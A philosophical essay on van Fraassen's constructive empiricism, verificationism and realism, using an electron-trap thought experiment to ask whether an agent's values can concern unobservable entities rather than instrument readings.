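# Constructive empiricism and values about unobservable entities

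## Unobservable entities, scientific realism and utility functions

Constructive empiricism is a view about the aim of science that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980. It concerns electrons, fields and other unobservable entities, meaning things that humans could not perceive with their unaided senses even if the things were present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservable ones. A pebble at the bottom of an ocean trench still counts as observable even if nobody ever looks at it. Philosophers of science disagree about whether to believe in unobservable entities. These entities also raise a question about values, namely whether a goal can concern an electron itself or only what people perceive when electrons are present.

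Suppose an agent, human or artificial, is instructed to keep a single electron inside a trap, a device that confines charged particles with electric and magnetic fields. The agent never perceives the electron. It has a meter whose needle stays within a certain band, and a physical theory that connects the needle to the electron. Suppose also that a fault lets the electron escape without moving the needle, and that nobody ever runs the further test that would reveal the loss. Two people might then disagree about what the agent was instructed to do. One might think that the agent has failed. The other might think that it has delivered everything anyone could have asked of it, since the needle, the trap and everything else a person could perceive are just as they would have been if the electron had stayed.

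### Meaning, belief and value

That disagreement mixes up three questions, about meaning, belief and value. The question of meaning is whether the sentence "the electron is in the trap" has any content beyond what it implies about needles and other observable things. The question of belief is whether the agent should believe the sentence is true, if it has such content. The question of value is whether the agent can want the electron to be in the trap, as distinct from wanting the needle to give a certain reading.

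In *Testability and Meaning*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1936) drew part of this distinction by separating the question of what a sentence means from the question of how anyone finds out whether it is true. He pointed out that nobody can check whether a sentence is true without understanding it. As an empiricist, he also wanted to connect the two questions very closely. He thought that anyone who knew what it would be to find a sentence true would know what the sentence meant.

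Value depends on meaning in much the same way. If "the electron is in the trap" means nothing beyond the behaviour of instrument needles, then the agent has nothing further to want. Value seems much less closely tied to belief. A woman whose brother has gone missing can hope that he is alive while having no opinion on whether he is. It is less obvious that her case carries over to things no human could ever perceive, but it should at least make us hesitate to infer that an agent who does not believe in electrons cannot care about them.

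### The verification criterion

The most drastic way to dismiss the instruction's extra demand is to deny that it means anything. The logical positivists, whose movement grew out of a discussion group in 1920s Vienna, held that a sentence outside logic and mathematics has factual meaning only if experience could verify it. *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* (2022) traces the slogan that the meaning of a sentence is the method of its verification to Friedrich Waismann in 1930. Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the group, applied this view to physics in *Positivism and Realism* (1932, reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*). He argued that to say a physical thing exists is to state an endless series of conditionals of the form "under conditions x, data y occur". "There is an electron in the trap" would then mean something like "at this voltage the needle moves so far, with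 that detector in place a click follows", and so on without limit. Schlick required only that verification be possible in principle, so he accepted statements about a mountain on the far side of the moon, which nobody in 1932 could inspect. He rejected the claim that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any external effect. He concluded that someone who makes this claim asserts nothing, because they cannot explain what would be different without the nucleus.

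Empiricists struggled to state the criterion exactly. Carl Hempel, himself a logical empiricist, reviewed their attempts in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). A demand for conclusive verification makes the laws of physics meaningless, because no finite set of observations entails a law about all electrons. A. J. Ayer required only that a sentence, joined to other premises, yield some observation that those premises do not yield alone. Any sentence can meet this requirement. For example, "the absolute is perfect" meets it if one adds the premise that if the absolute is perfect, this apple is red. Translating sentences into observational terms also failed. Suppose that "this object has a temperature of c degrees" means "if a thermometer touches this object, it reads c". In the standard logic of the time, an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true, so an object that no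 thermometer touches has every temperature at once. Carnap fell back on partial definitions, which fix the use of a term only where the test conditions hold, but Hempel doubted that even these could introduce a term like "electric field". Nor can sentences be tested against experience one at a time. The hypothesis that the tuberculosis germ is rod-shaped has no consequence for what anyone sees down a microscope until one adds a theory of the microscope. Critics also asked whether the criterion was meaningful by its own standard. Hempel answered that it is a proposal about how to use language, which can be more or less adequate but is neither true nor false.

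Most philosophers gave up the criterion, but Leitgeb defends it in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, and Justus argues in *Verificationism* that amendments can save Ayer's and Carnap's versions. For a theory of value, it matters what kind of criterion is being saved. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, distinguishes a test of whether a sentence has factual meaning, which Carnap proposed in 1928, from an account of what that meaning consists in, which Ludwig Wittgenstein put forward in conversations in 1929 and 1930. Only the account would reduce the meaning of the agent's instruction to a set of meter readings. "The electron is in the trap" can easily pass the test whether or not it means something beyond its observable consequences. Hempel, whose final criterion was a test of this sort, thought that scientific statements have a "surplus meaning" beyond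 anything that observation sentences express. That alone does not make him a realist, because he located the surplus in a statement's logical ties to the other statements of its language and left open whether theoretical terms stand for anything.

Even the strict doctrine allowed people to have values about things they would never observe. Schlick ridiculed the idea that a positivist must be a bad parent who takes his children to be complexes of his own sense-impressions and therefore sees no sense in providing for them after his death. On his view, statements about what will exist after our deaths have a verifiable meaning, so a positivist can understand them and act on them like anybody else. By the same reasoning, a positivist could want the electron to stay in its trap although nobody will run the test, because somebody could. But he could not want the idle nucleus to stay in its electron.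 Hans Reichenbach replaced verification with probability so that sentences about the temperature inside the sun would count as meaningful, but he kept this limit. For him, two sentences have the same meaning if every possible observation gives them the same probability, so a preference for one over the other would be a preference between two wordings.

### What scientific realists are committed to

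Scientific realists deny that electrons can be reduced to observations, but they also make other claims, and their opponents do not all reject the same ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides scientific realism into a metaphysical, a semantic and an epistemological part.

Realists make the metaphysical claim that the world the sciences investigate exists independently of anyone's mind. Idealists deny this, and so, in a subtler way, do philosophers in the Kantian tradition who think that the world as science describes it depends partly on people's concepts. The Vienna positivists regarded the dispute as empty. *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism* retells a story Carnap told in 1928 about a realist and an idealist who map the same mountain in Africa. They agree about everything they observed but disagree about whether the mountain is real or a construction from their sensations.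 Carnap thought that once they agreed on the observations, there was nothing left to disagree about.

The semantic part is to read scientific claims literally, as true or false statements about what they appear to be about. "There is an electron in the trap" is then true only if there is an electron and it is in the trap. Traditional instrumentalists rejected this and treated talk of electrons as a device for predicting observations, with no literal meaning of its own. Other antirealists have read it as shorthand for claims about observable things. Schlick is hard to classify because he called himself an empirical realist and insisted that atoms are as real as trees, but also held that a statement about any physical body could be turned into an equivalent statement about the lawful occurrence of sensations. A realist will feel that this equivalence undermines his claim that atoms are real.

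The epistemological part is the claim that our best theories, taken literally, give us knowledge of both observable and unobservable things. Realists usually soften this by claiming only approximate truth, considering only mature and well-tested theories, and allowing that any particular theory may turn out wrong. A sceptic can accept that "electron" refers to something mind-independent if it refers at all, and still doubt that anyone has good enough reason to think electrons exist.

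Put this way, realism is a claim about what science has achieved. Van Fraassen instead defined it as the view that science aims to give a literally true story of what the world is like, and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his definition. This is a weaker claim, since people can aim at the truth and miss it every time, and many realists find it too weak. Van Fraassen agreed with realists that theories should be read literally, and he rejected the positivists' view of what theories mean. He disagreed with realists about how much belief accepting a theory requires.

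Which part of realism one gives up makes a large difference for the agent with the trap. Without the semantic part, its instruction may only be a demand about needles and detectors. If one gives up only the epistemological part, the instruction is still intelligibly about an electron, but the agent is unsure whether there is an electron to protect. None of the three parts is a claim about what to want, so a realist who accepts all three could be certain that the electron had escaped and not mind.

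### Utility, credence and expected utility

Decision theorists have a compact way of writing down what an agent wants and believes. A utility function assigns to each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. To get the expected utility of an act, one takes each state the world might be in, multiplies the agent's credence in that state by the utility of the outcome the act would have there, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the rule in the form it has in Leonard Savage's theory of 1954:

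U(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ)

Here f is an act, the sᵢ are the possible states of the world, f(sᵢ) is the outcome of the act in state sᵢ, u is the utility function and P is the agent's credence. On the orthodox theory of rational choice, one should prefer the act with the highest expected utility.

In the case of the trap, suppose that people have tested other traps of the same make and found that three in ten had lost their electron, so that the agent has a credence of 0.3 that its own trap will leak. It can leave the electron where it is, or go to some trouble and move it to a trap that never leaks. Let keeping the electron at no cost have utility 10, losing it utility 0, and keeping it at the cost of the move utility 8. (The 8 has a definite sense. It means that the agent would be indifferent between keeping the electron at that cost and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and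 a 0.2 chance of the worst. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utilities by lotteries of this kind.)

| Act | Present trap holds (0.7) | Present trap leaks (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the electron | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Move the electron | 8 | 8 | 8 |

This agent moves the electron. Another agent might have the same credences but care only about saving itself trouble and about the needle, which will stay in its band whatever happens. For this second agent, leaving the electron alone is worth 10 in both columns and moving it is worth 8, so it does nothing. Both agents follow the same rule of choice, but they act differently because their outcomes consist of different things.

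Meaning, belief and value each have a place in the table. Meaning determines whether there should be two columns or one. Schlick would have allowed only one if the instruction had been about his idle nucleus. The numbers at the head of the columns represent belief, and someone who declines to have any opinion about electrons will find them hard to fill in. Value determines whether an act's entries differ between columns.

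Expected utility theory does not favour either agent. Savage's axioms require preferences to fit together in certain ways (someone who likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, must like C at least as much as A), and he proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The axioms do not restrict what the preferences are about. Savage separated states, which the agent is uncertain about, from outcomes, which matter to it, and an electron's location can be part of either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes outcomes as states of affairs that "ultimately affect and matter to an agent". In the mathematics, an outcome is just a member of a set chosen by whoever applies the theory. It does not have to reach the agent's experience, although "affect" could be read as implying that.

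That freedom makes it harder to work out from the outside what an agent values. If an agent cares about the electron but puts the chance of a leak at only 0.1, its expected utility is 9 from leaving it and 8 from moving it, so it also does nothing, just like the agent that cares about the needle. Savage separates belief from desire using preferences among bets, and a bet on whether the electron is still there can never be settled if nobody runs the test. His theorem survives because his theory also covers preferences among acts that no one could perform, but it doesn't much help an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour. Some economists hold that preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. They might reply that if no actual or hypothetical choice would distinguish the two agents, there is nothing left to find out, which resembles verificationism applied to the agent's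 values instead of to electrons. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and on that view two agents can behave alike and still want different things.

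## Van Fraassen's 1980 account of accepting a theory without believing all of it

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen offered empiricists a way to agree with realists about what "there is an electron in the trap" means without believing it. When philosophers gave up the verification criterion, some thought that antirealism about electrons was no longer defensible. If the sentence means what it appears to mean, and physicists who talk this way keep succeeding, it can seem pointless not to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the book with making antirealism respectable again, although few philosophers have adopted its view.

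Van Fraassen defined constructive empiricism as the view that science "aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate" and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. He defined scientific realism by the same two claims, with truth in place of empirical adequacy.

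### Reading a theory literally

Van Fraassen never gave a full account of literal construal, but he set two conditions for it. A literal reader must treat the theory's claims as statements that can be true or false, which instrumentalists refuse to do. The reader must also keep the logical relations among the things the theory describes. If the theory implies that something exists, the reader may elaborate on what it is but may not remove that implication. So a physicist may explain that an electron is an excitation of a field, but Schlick may not turn the electron into a series of conditionals about voltages and clicks, because those conditionals could all be true with nothing in the trap.

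The positivists had also hoped to separate theoretical vocabulary from observational vocabulary and, ideally, to do without the theoretical part. Van Fraassen thought this was hopeless, since people describe even ordinary objects in terms learned from theories. He applied the distinction between observable and unobservable to things instead of words. A voltmeter is observable even though the word "voltmeter" depends on electrical theory, and an electron is unobservable however plainly one describes it. He left the question of exactly what humans can observe to science, and his critics have disputed both where he drew the line and whether it matters.

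### Empirical adequacy, with a gas as the example

The logical empiricists usually treated a theory as a set of sentences, ideally derived from axioms in formal logic. Van Fraassen followed the philosopher Patrick Suppes in treating it as a family of mathematical structures, the theory's models. Each model is one way things could be if the theory is true. Van Fraassen calls the parts of a model that are candidates for representing observable phenomena its empirical substructures. He uses "appearances" for the structures that people can describe in reports of experiments and measurements. A theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one model such that all the appearances are isomorphic to empirical substructures of that model. Two structures are isomorphic if one can pair their elements one to one so that the relations in one structure match those in the other.

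Suppose a movable piston closes off a cylinder of gas at a constant temperature. An experimenter piles weights on the piston and records the gas's volume and its pressure, which she can see as the load the gas holds up. Her reports of 12 litres at 1 atmosphere, 6 litres at 2 atmospheres and 4 litres at 3 atmospheres describe the appearances.

The kinetic theory of gases, in its simplest form, describes the gas as a swarm of molecules that fly about and strike the walls. It relates the pressure p to the volume V by

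p = N m ⟨v²⟩ / 3V

where N is the number of molecules, m is the mass of each and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of their squared speeds. A model of this theory specifies how many molecules there are, how heavy they are and how each of them moves, along with the volume and pressure at each moment. To get its empirical substructure, strike out the molecules and keep the volumes and pressures.

In a model where N m ⟨v²⟩ / 3 equals 12 litre-atmospheres, the pressure at 12, 6 and 4 litres is 1, 2 and 3 atmospheres. The appearances fit into this model because, when we pair each of the experimenter's reports with the model state that has the same volume, the pressures agree, and so do the relations between the states, such as half the volume going with twice the pressure.

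These reports fit equally well into another model, with twice as many molecules, each half as heavy and moving at the same speeds, because N m ⟨v²⟩ is the same. Someone who believes that the theory is adequate to these reports doesn't have to choose between the two models, or believe that either is right about what is in the cylinder. For all she believes, it might contain a continuous springy fluid. Further observations, such as how quickly a smell spreads through the gas, may rule out one of the models.

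Those further observations matter because "all the appearances" covers every actual observable phenomenon in the theory's domain, past, present and future, including those nobody ever observes. Empirical adequacy is therefore a demanding standard, and the simple kinetic theory fails it because real gases depart from the formula at high pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Richard Healey, who pointed out in 2019 that scientists accept many of their best theories while knowing that these theories don't fit everything. The natural fix is to restrict the belief. An engineer who uses the formula to design a bicycle pump presumably believes only that it is close to right for air at moderate pressures.

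Michael Friedman raised a different problem in 1982. According to the kinetic theory, the pressure of a gas is the effect of molecules hitting the walls. It then seems that no one can believe in the pressure while staying agnostic about the molecules. Van Fraassen can answer this because he defines empirical adequacy in terms of structures. To believe that the theory is empirically adequate is to believe that the observed pressures fit somewhere in one of its models. An agnostic can believe this without believing the theory's statement about what pressure is, so she lacks the premise she would need to infer the molecules from the pressure.

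### Acceptance and Millikan's oil drops

According to van Fraassen, people who accept a theory believe that it is empirically adequate and also commit themselves to a research programme. They use the theory's concepts to deal with new phenomena, and they bet that they can account for all the relevant phenomena without giving the theory up. Their reasons for this commitment are partly practical, and it can be more or less firm. Someone firmly committed to the kinetic theory will take on the role of explainer. If asked why a sealed can bursts in a fire, she will answer that the molecules speed up and hit the walls harder, without adding that she has no opinion on whether there are molecules. Van Fraassen uses this to explain why scientists so often talk as if they believed their theories completely. Critics have doubted whether someone who behaves like this in every respect differs from a believer.

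Laboratory work seems to create a difficulty for van Fraassen. Between about 1909 and 1913, the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, and it is odd to say that he did so if one has no opinion on whether electrons exist. Van Fraassen discussed such experiments in the book and in *Theory Construction and Experiment*, a paper from the same period.

Millikan sprayed oil droplets between two horizontal metal plates and followed single droplets through a small telescope. With no voltage across the plates, a droplet falls at a steady speed v₁, at which the drag of the air balances its weight w (less the buoyancy of the air). With the voltage on, a droplet with charge q rises in the electric field F at a steady speed v₂. If drag is proportional to speed, with constant k, then

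w = k v₁ and F q − w = k v₂

and therefore

q = (w / F) · (v₁ + v₂) / v₁

Now and then a droplet gains or loses some charge, and its rising speed changes abruptly while its falling speed stays the same. When Millikan compared the sum of the two speeds, v₁ + v₂, for one droplet before and after such changes, the sums were in whole-number ratios, as they should be if charge comes in equal units. He could work out the droplet's weight from its falling speed and the viscosity of air, which gave him the size of the unit. In modern terms it is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs.

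On the usual reading, electrons had this charge all along and Millikan found out what it was. On van Fraassen's account, physicists already had a theory on which charge comes in units, but the theory had a blank where the size of the unit should go. Millikan used the motions of the droplets to work out how the blank had to be filled for the theory to be empirically adequate. Van Fraassen called such experimentation the continuation of theory construction by other means. His description fits what Millikan did and doesn't require anyone to believe in electrons, but it doesn't explain why quite different experiments lead physicists to fill the blank with the same number. Realists would say this agreement would be a miracle if there were no electrons.

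### The aim of science and what individuals believe

Van Fraassen's thesis is about the aim of science and is not advice against believing in electrons. By the aim of science, he means whatever determines success in science as such. He compares science to chess, where the aim is checkmate even if a player wants fame or money. Scientists may likewise want prizes, or the truth about electrons. Mohler and Monton (2025), in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that van Fraassen allows science to have aims besides empirical adequacy, as long as truth about unobservable things is not among them.

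In *The agnostic subtly probabilified* (1998), van Fraassen distinguished scientific gnostics from scientific agnostics. A gnostic believes that the science she accepts is true. An agnostic believes that the science she accepts is empirically adequate, but doesn't believe that it is true or that it is false. Constructive empiricists can be gnostics who regard their belief in electrons as going beyond what science requires. It is also logically possible for realists to be agnostics, though they would have to admit that they don't accept the theory in the realist's sense. Van Fraassen later illustrated agnosticism with a person who has always believed that light exists and then notices that she has only seen illuminated things, never light itself. She could have believed everything optics implies about what people see and left open whether light exists.

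Empirical adequacy already goes far beyond the evidence, so one may ask why van Fraassen does not settle for a weaker aim. Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, answer by placing the possible aims of science on a scale, from theories that are true to theories that are right only about what people are observing right now. Empiricists are drawn towards the modest end. But if science aimed only to match what people actually observe, scientists would have no scientific reason to produce a phenomenon that nobody has seen before, and good scientists do this all the time. Monton and van Fraassen think that empirical adequacy is about the most modest aim that still makes sense of such experiments. To the objection that one may as well go on to believe the whole theory, van Fraassen replied in 1980 that it is no principle of epistemology that "one might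 as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb".

Van Fraassen can't use two well-known antirealist arguments. One is that rival theories can agree about everything observable, so it is irrational to believe any of them. The other is that most past theories turned out false, so it is irrational to believe present ones. Both conflict with his voluntarism about belief, the view that any opinion is rational so long as it doesn't make a person inconsistent or incoherent. By that standard, it isn't irrational to believe in electrons. Gideon Rosen noticed in 1994 that the argument from rival theories would also make it irrational to believe that a theory is empirically adequate, because "this theory fits all observable phenomena" and "this theory fits everything observed so far" agree about all the evidence anyone has.

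### What scientists said when asked

Philosophers had often assumed that scientists would side with the realists. For *Scientific Realism in the Wild* (2020), Beebe and Dellsén surveyed 1,798 researchers in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science between November 2016 and July 2017. The participants rated fourteen statements on a seven-point scale from "Completely Disagree" to "Completely Agree".

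Two of the statements were meant to capture van Fraassen's antirealism. One was that scientists can do their daily work without believing that any theory they rely on is a literally correct description of the world. The other was that people should judge theories by how useful they are for systematising experience and developing technology, not by how accurately they depict an underlying reality. Beebe and Dellsén reversed the scores on these two statements, so a higher number in the table always means a more realist answer. A score of 4 is neutral. The first column of numbers gives the scores for a more standard realist statement, that the most successful and best-tested theories are at least approximately true.

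| Field | Best theories approximately true | Daily work requires literal belief | Judge theories by accuracy, not usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Chemistry | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Biology | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Economics | 5.7 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Psychology | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Sociology | 5.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Anthropology | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| History and philosophy of science | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

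When Beebe and Dellsén averaged the two van Fraassen items, no field scored above the midpoint, and they concluded that most scientists are antirealists of some kind by van Fraassen's definition. This seems too strong. The answers about usefulness were close to neutral, so most of the antirealism comes from the statement about daily business, which a convinced realist could accept. A chemist who is certain that molecules exist can grant that a colleague without that belief would run the same reactions just as well. The item about usefulness isn't quite van Fraassen's view either, since a theory can be useful while getting many observable things wrong. Beebe and Dellsén deliberately avoided terms like "unobservable" and "empirical adequacy" as too technical. This made the questions easier to answer, but it also made the responses harder to interpret.

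More interestingly, the items had little to do with one another. Researchers who thought that the best theories are approximately true were about as likely as anyone else to say that daily work doesn't require belief (the correlation was 0.04). In a factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, van Fraassen's two items grouped separately from the standard realist ones. In *Realism Proliferation*, the philosopher of science John Norton complains that van Fraassen departs from the original idea of realism by defining it in terms of aims and beliefs, and the scientists' answers give Norton some support. But van Fraassen could welcome the separation, because he too distinguishes what someone believes about electrons from what they think science is for.

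Two later surveys suggest that distinction is useful. In *Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism*, Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber had 384 physicists rate statements from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). "Electrons exist" averaged 85.3, but the claim that the most important goal of physics is to give us true theories averaged only 49.8. This is roughly what one would expect if many physicists were gnostics who doubt the realist account of science's aim, although a physicist might also think truth is one important goal among several. In *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*, Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026) surveyed 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists. The scientists leaned towards realism overall, but those in the most realist fields were also the most sceptical about unobservable entities. A high realism score on a questionnaire is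 evidently a poor guide to whether someone believes in the unobservable entities their field posits.

It is also unclear how far any survey could settle the matter. Van Fraassen argued in 1994 that who counts as a scientist depends in part on what one takes the aim of science to be, so a pollster has to take a view on that aim before choosing whom to ask. It would still surely count against his account if it implied that scientists were widely mistaken about what they were doing, but the surveys provide no evidence that it does.

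### Norton's charge of scepticism

Norton thinks constructive empiricism has a more basic problem than its treatment of unobservable entities such as electrons. In *Constructive Empiricism*, a 2023 draft chapter revised in September 2025, he argues that the view rests on complete scepticism about induction, which is inference from what we have observed to what we have not. He first notes that van Fraassen explains what it is to accept a theory but never explains which theories deserve acceptance. Realists restrict their claims to mature theories, which Norton takes to mean theories with overwhelming evidence behind them, and he finds no comparable restriction in van Fraassen.

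Norton then turns to a passage where van Fraassen seems to anticipate the problem. In 1980 van Fraassen denied that evidence ever warrants concluding that a theory is true if it has implications about unobservable things. But the experimenter's three readings don't entail anything about her next reading either. If conclusions that go beyond the evidence are unwarranted, she has no warrant for expecting 3 litres at 4 atmospheres. Van Fraassen called this result "quite unacceptable", because people reach conclusions beyond their evidence every day and it would be sophistry to call them irrational for it. Norton says he can't understand the answer that follows. He adds that van Fraassen's later work dropped the assurance that such everyday conclusions are rational. Van Fraassen called inductive logic "a make-believe theory" in 1985, and in 2007 he wrote that he did not think there was such a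 thing as induction in any form. Norton would rename the view "constructive skepticism". He considers it more extreme than the position of Karl Popper, who also rejected induction but at least offered a substitute, the method of conjectures and refutations.

The answer that defeats Norton seems to be roughly that people choose a policy for how far to go beyond their evidence. One policy is to count evidence for a theory as support for its truth, and a more cautious one is to count it only as support for the theory's empirical adequacy. The two policies give the same result for a claim about the next reading, because a claim purely about observable things is true exactly if it is empirically adequate. So someone who follows the cautious policy can still expect 3 litres at 4 atmospheres. Agnosticism about molecules therefore doesn't require agnosticism about gauges and pistons, but this doesn't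 show that the evidence favours the cautious policy over the bolder one, or over believing nothing beyond the readings.

Voluntarism gives van Fraassen a further reply. A traditional sceptic argues that we ought not to believe what we cannot justify. Van Fraassen accepts that there is no purely epistemic warrant for going beyond the evidence, but he denies that rational people need one. *The False Hopes of Traditional Epistemology* (van Fraassen, 2000) rejects attempts to prove in advance, or to show with the help of science, that our methods of forming beliefs are sound, and it proposes an epistemology for empiricists that does without either. On this view, the experimenter is rational to expect 3 litres. Norton can fairly respond that someone who expects 5 litres, and whose opinions are equally coherent, is then rational too. If van Fraassen cannot object to the second person's expectation,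 it is hard to see how he can explain why science is a better way to form expectations than guesswork.

That is a serious objection to van Fraassen's theory of rational belief, but constructive empiricism doesn't depend on that theory. Monton and van Fraassen separate the thesis about science's aim from van Fraassen's wider empiricism when they discuss possibility and necessity, and one can do the same here. A philosopher who thinks that evidence strongly supports the gas law can still hold that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and she would escape Norton's charge. But if she is also agnostic about molecules, she will need to explain why evidence should justify beliefs about pistons that nobody has looked at but not about the molecules inside. Van Fraassen conceded in 2007 that purely epistemic warrant could not be the rationale for stopping at the observable.

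## What the 1980 account implies for values

Constructive empiricism implies that a person can have a wish about an electron without believing in electrons. Anyone who reads theories literally, as van Fraassen does, has to accept that such a wish has content. Constructive empiricism is a view about science, however, and does not settle what anyone should want.

### Wanting what one does not believe in

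The electron might stay in its trap, or it might escape without moving the needle. Read literally, "the electron is in the trap" is true in the first case and false in the second, and that difference is enough for someone to wish for one rather than the other. Someone who wants the electron to stay gets what she wants only if it stays, even if she never forms an opinion about what happened.

Van Fraassen can't avoid this by denying that the two cases differ, because his own position depends on such differences. If possibilities that agree about everything observable were the same possibility, any empirically adequate theory would be true, and an agnostic would have nothing to be agnostic about. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) argued that if we realise that one proposition could be true without another, we can believe the first without believing the second. He was defending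 the claim that we can believe a theory is empirically adequate without believing it is true. The same reasoning seems to apply to wanting. The needle could stay in its band without the electron staying in the trap, so someone who realises this can want either one without the other.

The woman whose brother is missing knows that she has a brother, whereas an agnostic has no opinion on whether there was ever an electron in the trap, so it sounds odd for her to want *it* to stay. She can instead want a state of affairs, namely that there be an electron in the trap. But then she has to decide how she regards the possibility that there are no electrons and something else moves the needles. That possibility is as bad as an escape if she wants there to be an electron in the trap, but as good as success if she only wants no electron to get out. The instruction to keep the electron in the trap doesn't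 settle which of these is meant, since whoever gave it presumably assumed that the electron existed. An agnostic can therefore still have wants about electrons, but she has to be more explicit than a believer about what they are.

It is harder to say what someone wants when her wish is about something unobservable and the theory of it turns out to be badly wrong. Van Fraassen describes a tabletop apparatus, built by the physicist Arthur Zajonc, in which a lamp shines into a box without illuminating anything inside. An observer who looks through the viewport sees only black until she moves a lever that brings objects into the beam, where they shine brightly. Suppose she wants there to be light in the box. The ancient atomists thought that light consists of tiny, fast particles, and if they were right, she wants the box to contain some of them. Aristotle thought that the presence of light was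 just a state of transparency in whatever lies between us and the things we see. Van Fraassen takes Aristotle's theory to imply that there is no such thing as light, but it would be strange to tell the observer that her wish had therefore failed. Perhaps she wanted whatever makes the objects shine. Realists also have to explain what a word like "light" refers to when theories change, so this isn't a special problem for agnostics. Still, it suggests that a wish about something unobservable can have content that isn't perfectly definite.

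Anyone who denies that such a wish has content would have to return to something like Schlick's view, on which talk about electrons amounts to talk about what people would observe. A reviewer of *The Scientific Image* wrote in the London Review of Books that van Fraassen was "spared the impossible task" of reducing statements about atomic particles to reports of observations. He can hardly give up that reduction for beliefs and keep it for wishes, because people use the same sentences to state both. One can still think that the wish is silly, or that it doesn't matter whether it comes true, but those are opinions about value and need their own arguments.

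### Four kinds of value

Van Fraassen's 1980 account doesn't classify values, so the labels and definitions below are not his. They do rely on his distinction between the observable part of a model and the rest. Let M be a complete way the world might be, and let E(M) be its observable part, including observable things and events that nobody ever observes. Let U(M) be the utility an agent assigns to M.

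An agent has observable-only values if it ranks two worlds equally whenever their observable parts are the same:

E(M) = E(M′) implies U(M) = U(M′)

One can then work out the utility of a world from its observable part alone. For any observable part e, let V(e) be the utility of the worlds whose observable part is e. The condition guarantees that these worlds all have the same utility, so there is only one number V(e) could be, and

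U(M) = V(E(M))

An agent has literal values if U(M) and U(M′) differ for at least one pair of worlds M and M′ with the same observable part. The agent that wants the electron to be in the trap has literal values. So does an agent that cares mostly about the needle and a little about the electron.

Let I(M) be the complete record of what the agent itself senses in M. An agent has input-only values if its utility depends only on that record, so that U(M) = W(I(M)) for some function W. If the record is observable, as a printed strip of meter readings is, then I(M) is part of E(M), and input-only values are a special case of observable-only values. But many observable-only values aren't input-only. Someone who wants a certain pebble to stay at the bottom of an ocean trench, and who will never go and look, cares about something observable that will never affect her senses.

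No condition on U can define reduced values, because what makes a value reduced is a claim about meaning. An agent with reduced values wants "the electron to be in the trap" but holds that these words mean nothing beyond certain observable consequences. It matters whether those consequences include only what observable things actually do, such as the needle staying in its band, or also what would happen if somebody ran a test that nobody in fact runs, as Schlick's conditionals do.

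The table compares these values across three worlds in which the agent watches the needle through a camera. In world A the electron stays. In world B it escapes and nothing observable changes. In world C the electron escapes and the needle drops, but the camera has frozen, so the agent's screen still shows the needle in its band. World C therefore separates observable-only values from input-only values.

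| Kind of value | What the agent wants | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The electron in the trap | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Observable-only | The needle in its band | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Input-only | A screen that shows the needle in its band | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reduced to actual events | "The electron in the trap", meaning that the needle is in its band | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reduced to possible tests | "The electron in the trap", meaning that tests would turn out a certain way | 10 | 0 | 0 |

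Worlds A and B look identical and differ only in where the electron is. The agent with literal values loses everything it cares about in B. So does the agent whose values reduce to possible tests, because a test in B would have shown that the trap was empty.

That last zero is open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen thinks that the truth of a statement about what would have happened depends on what the speaker holds fixed. "If Tom were to light the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if we hold fixed that the fuse leads to a barrel of gunpowder, but false if we hold fixed that Tom is terrified of explosions and would light a fuse only after disconnecting it. Similarly, whether someone testing the trap in B would have found it empty depends on what we hold fixed about her. If she never tests a trap without first servicing it, she would have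 repaired the fault before the electron got out. If van Fraassen is right about such statements, an agent whose values reduce to possible tests has no definite preference between A and B until somebody decides what to hold fixed. An agent with literal values doesn't have this problem, because where the electron is doesn't depend on how anyone describes an imaginary test.

### Values that rank worlds alike but differ in meaning

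In the table, the observable-only agent has the same numbers as the agent whose values reduce to actual events, and the literal agent has the same numbers as the agent whose values reduce to possible tests. Agents with the same utilities and credences have the same expected utilities, so one can't tell the members of either pair apart by offering them choices among these worlds.

The observable-only agent and the agent that reduces its goal to the needle do disagree about what they have achieved. Suppose both learn that they are in world B, and someone asks whether they carried out the instruction to keep the electron in the trap. The observable-only agent can answer that it didn't, and that it never cared about that part. The other agent will answer that it did, because it takes "the electron is in the trap" to mean that the needle is in its band. Whoever gave the instruction would probably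 be dissatisfied with both agents, but only the observable-only agent has told them that the electron is gone.

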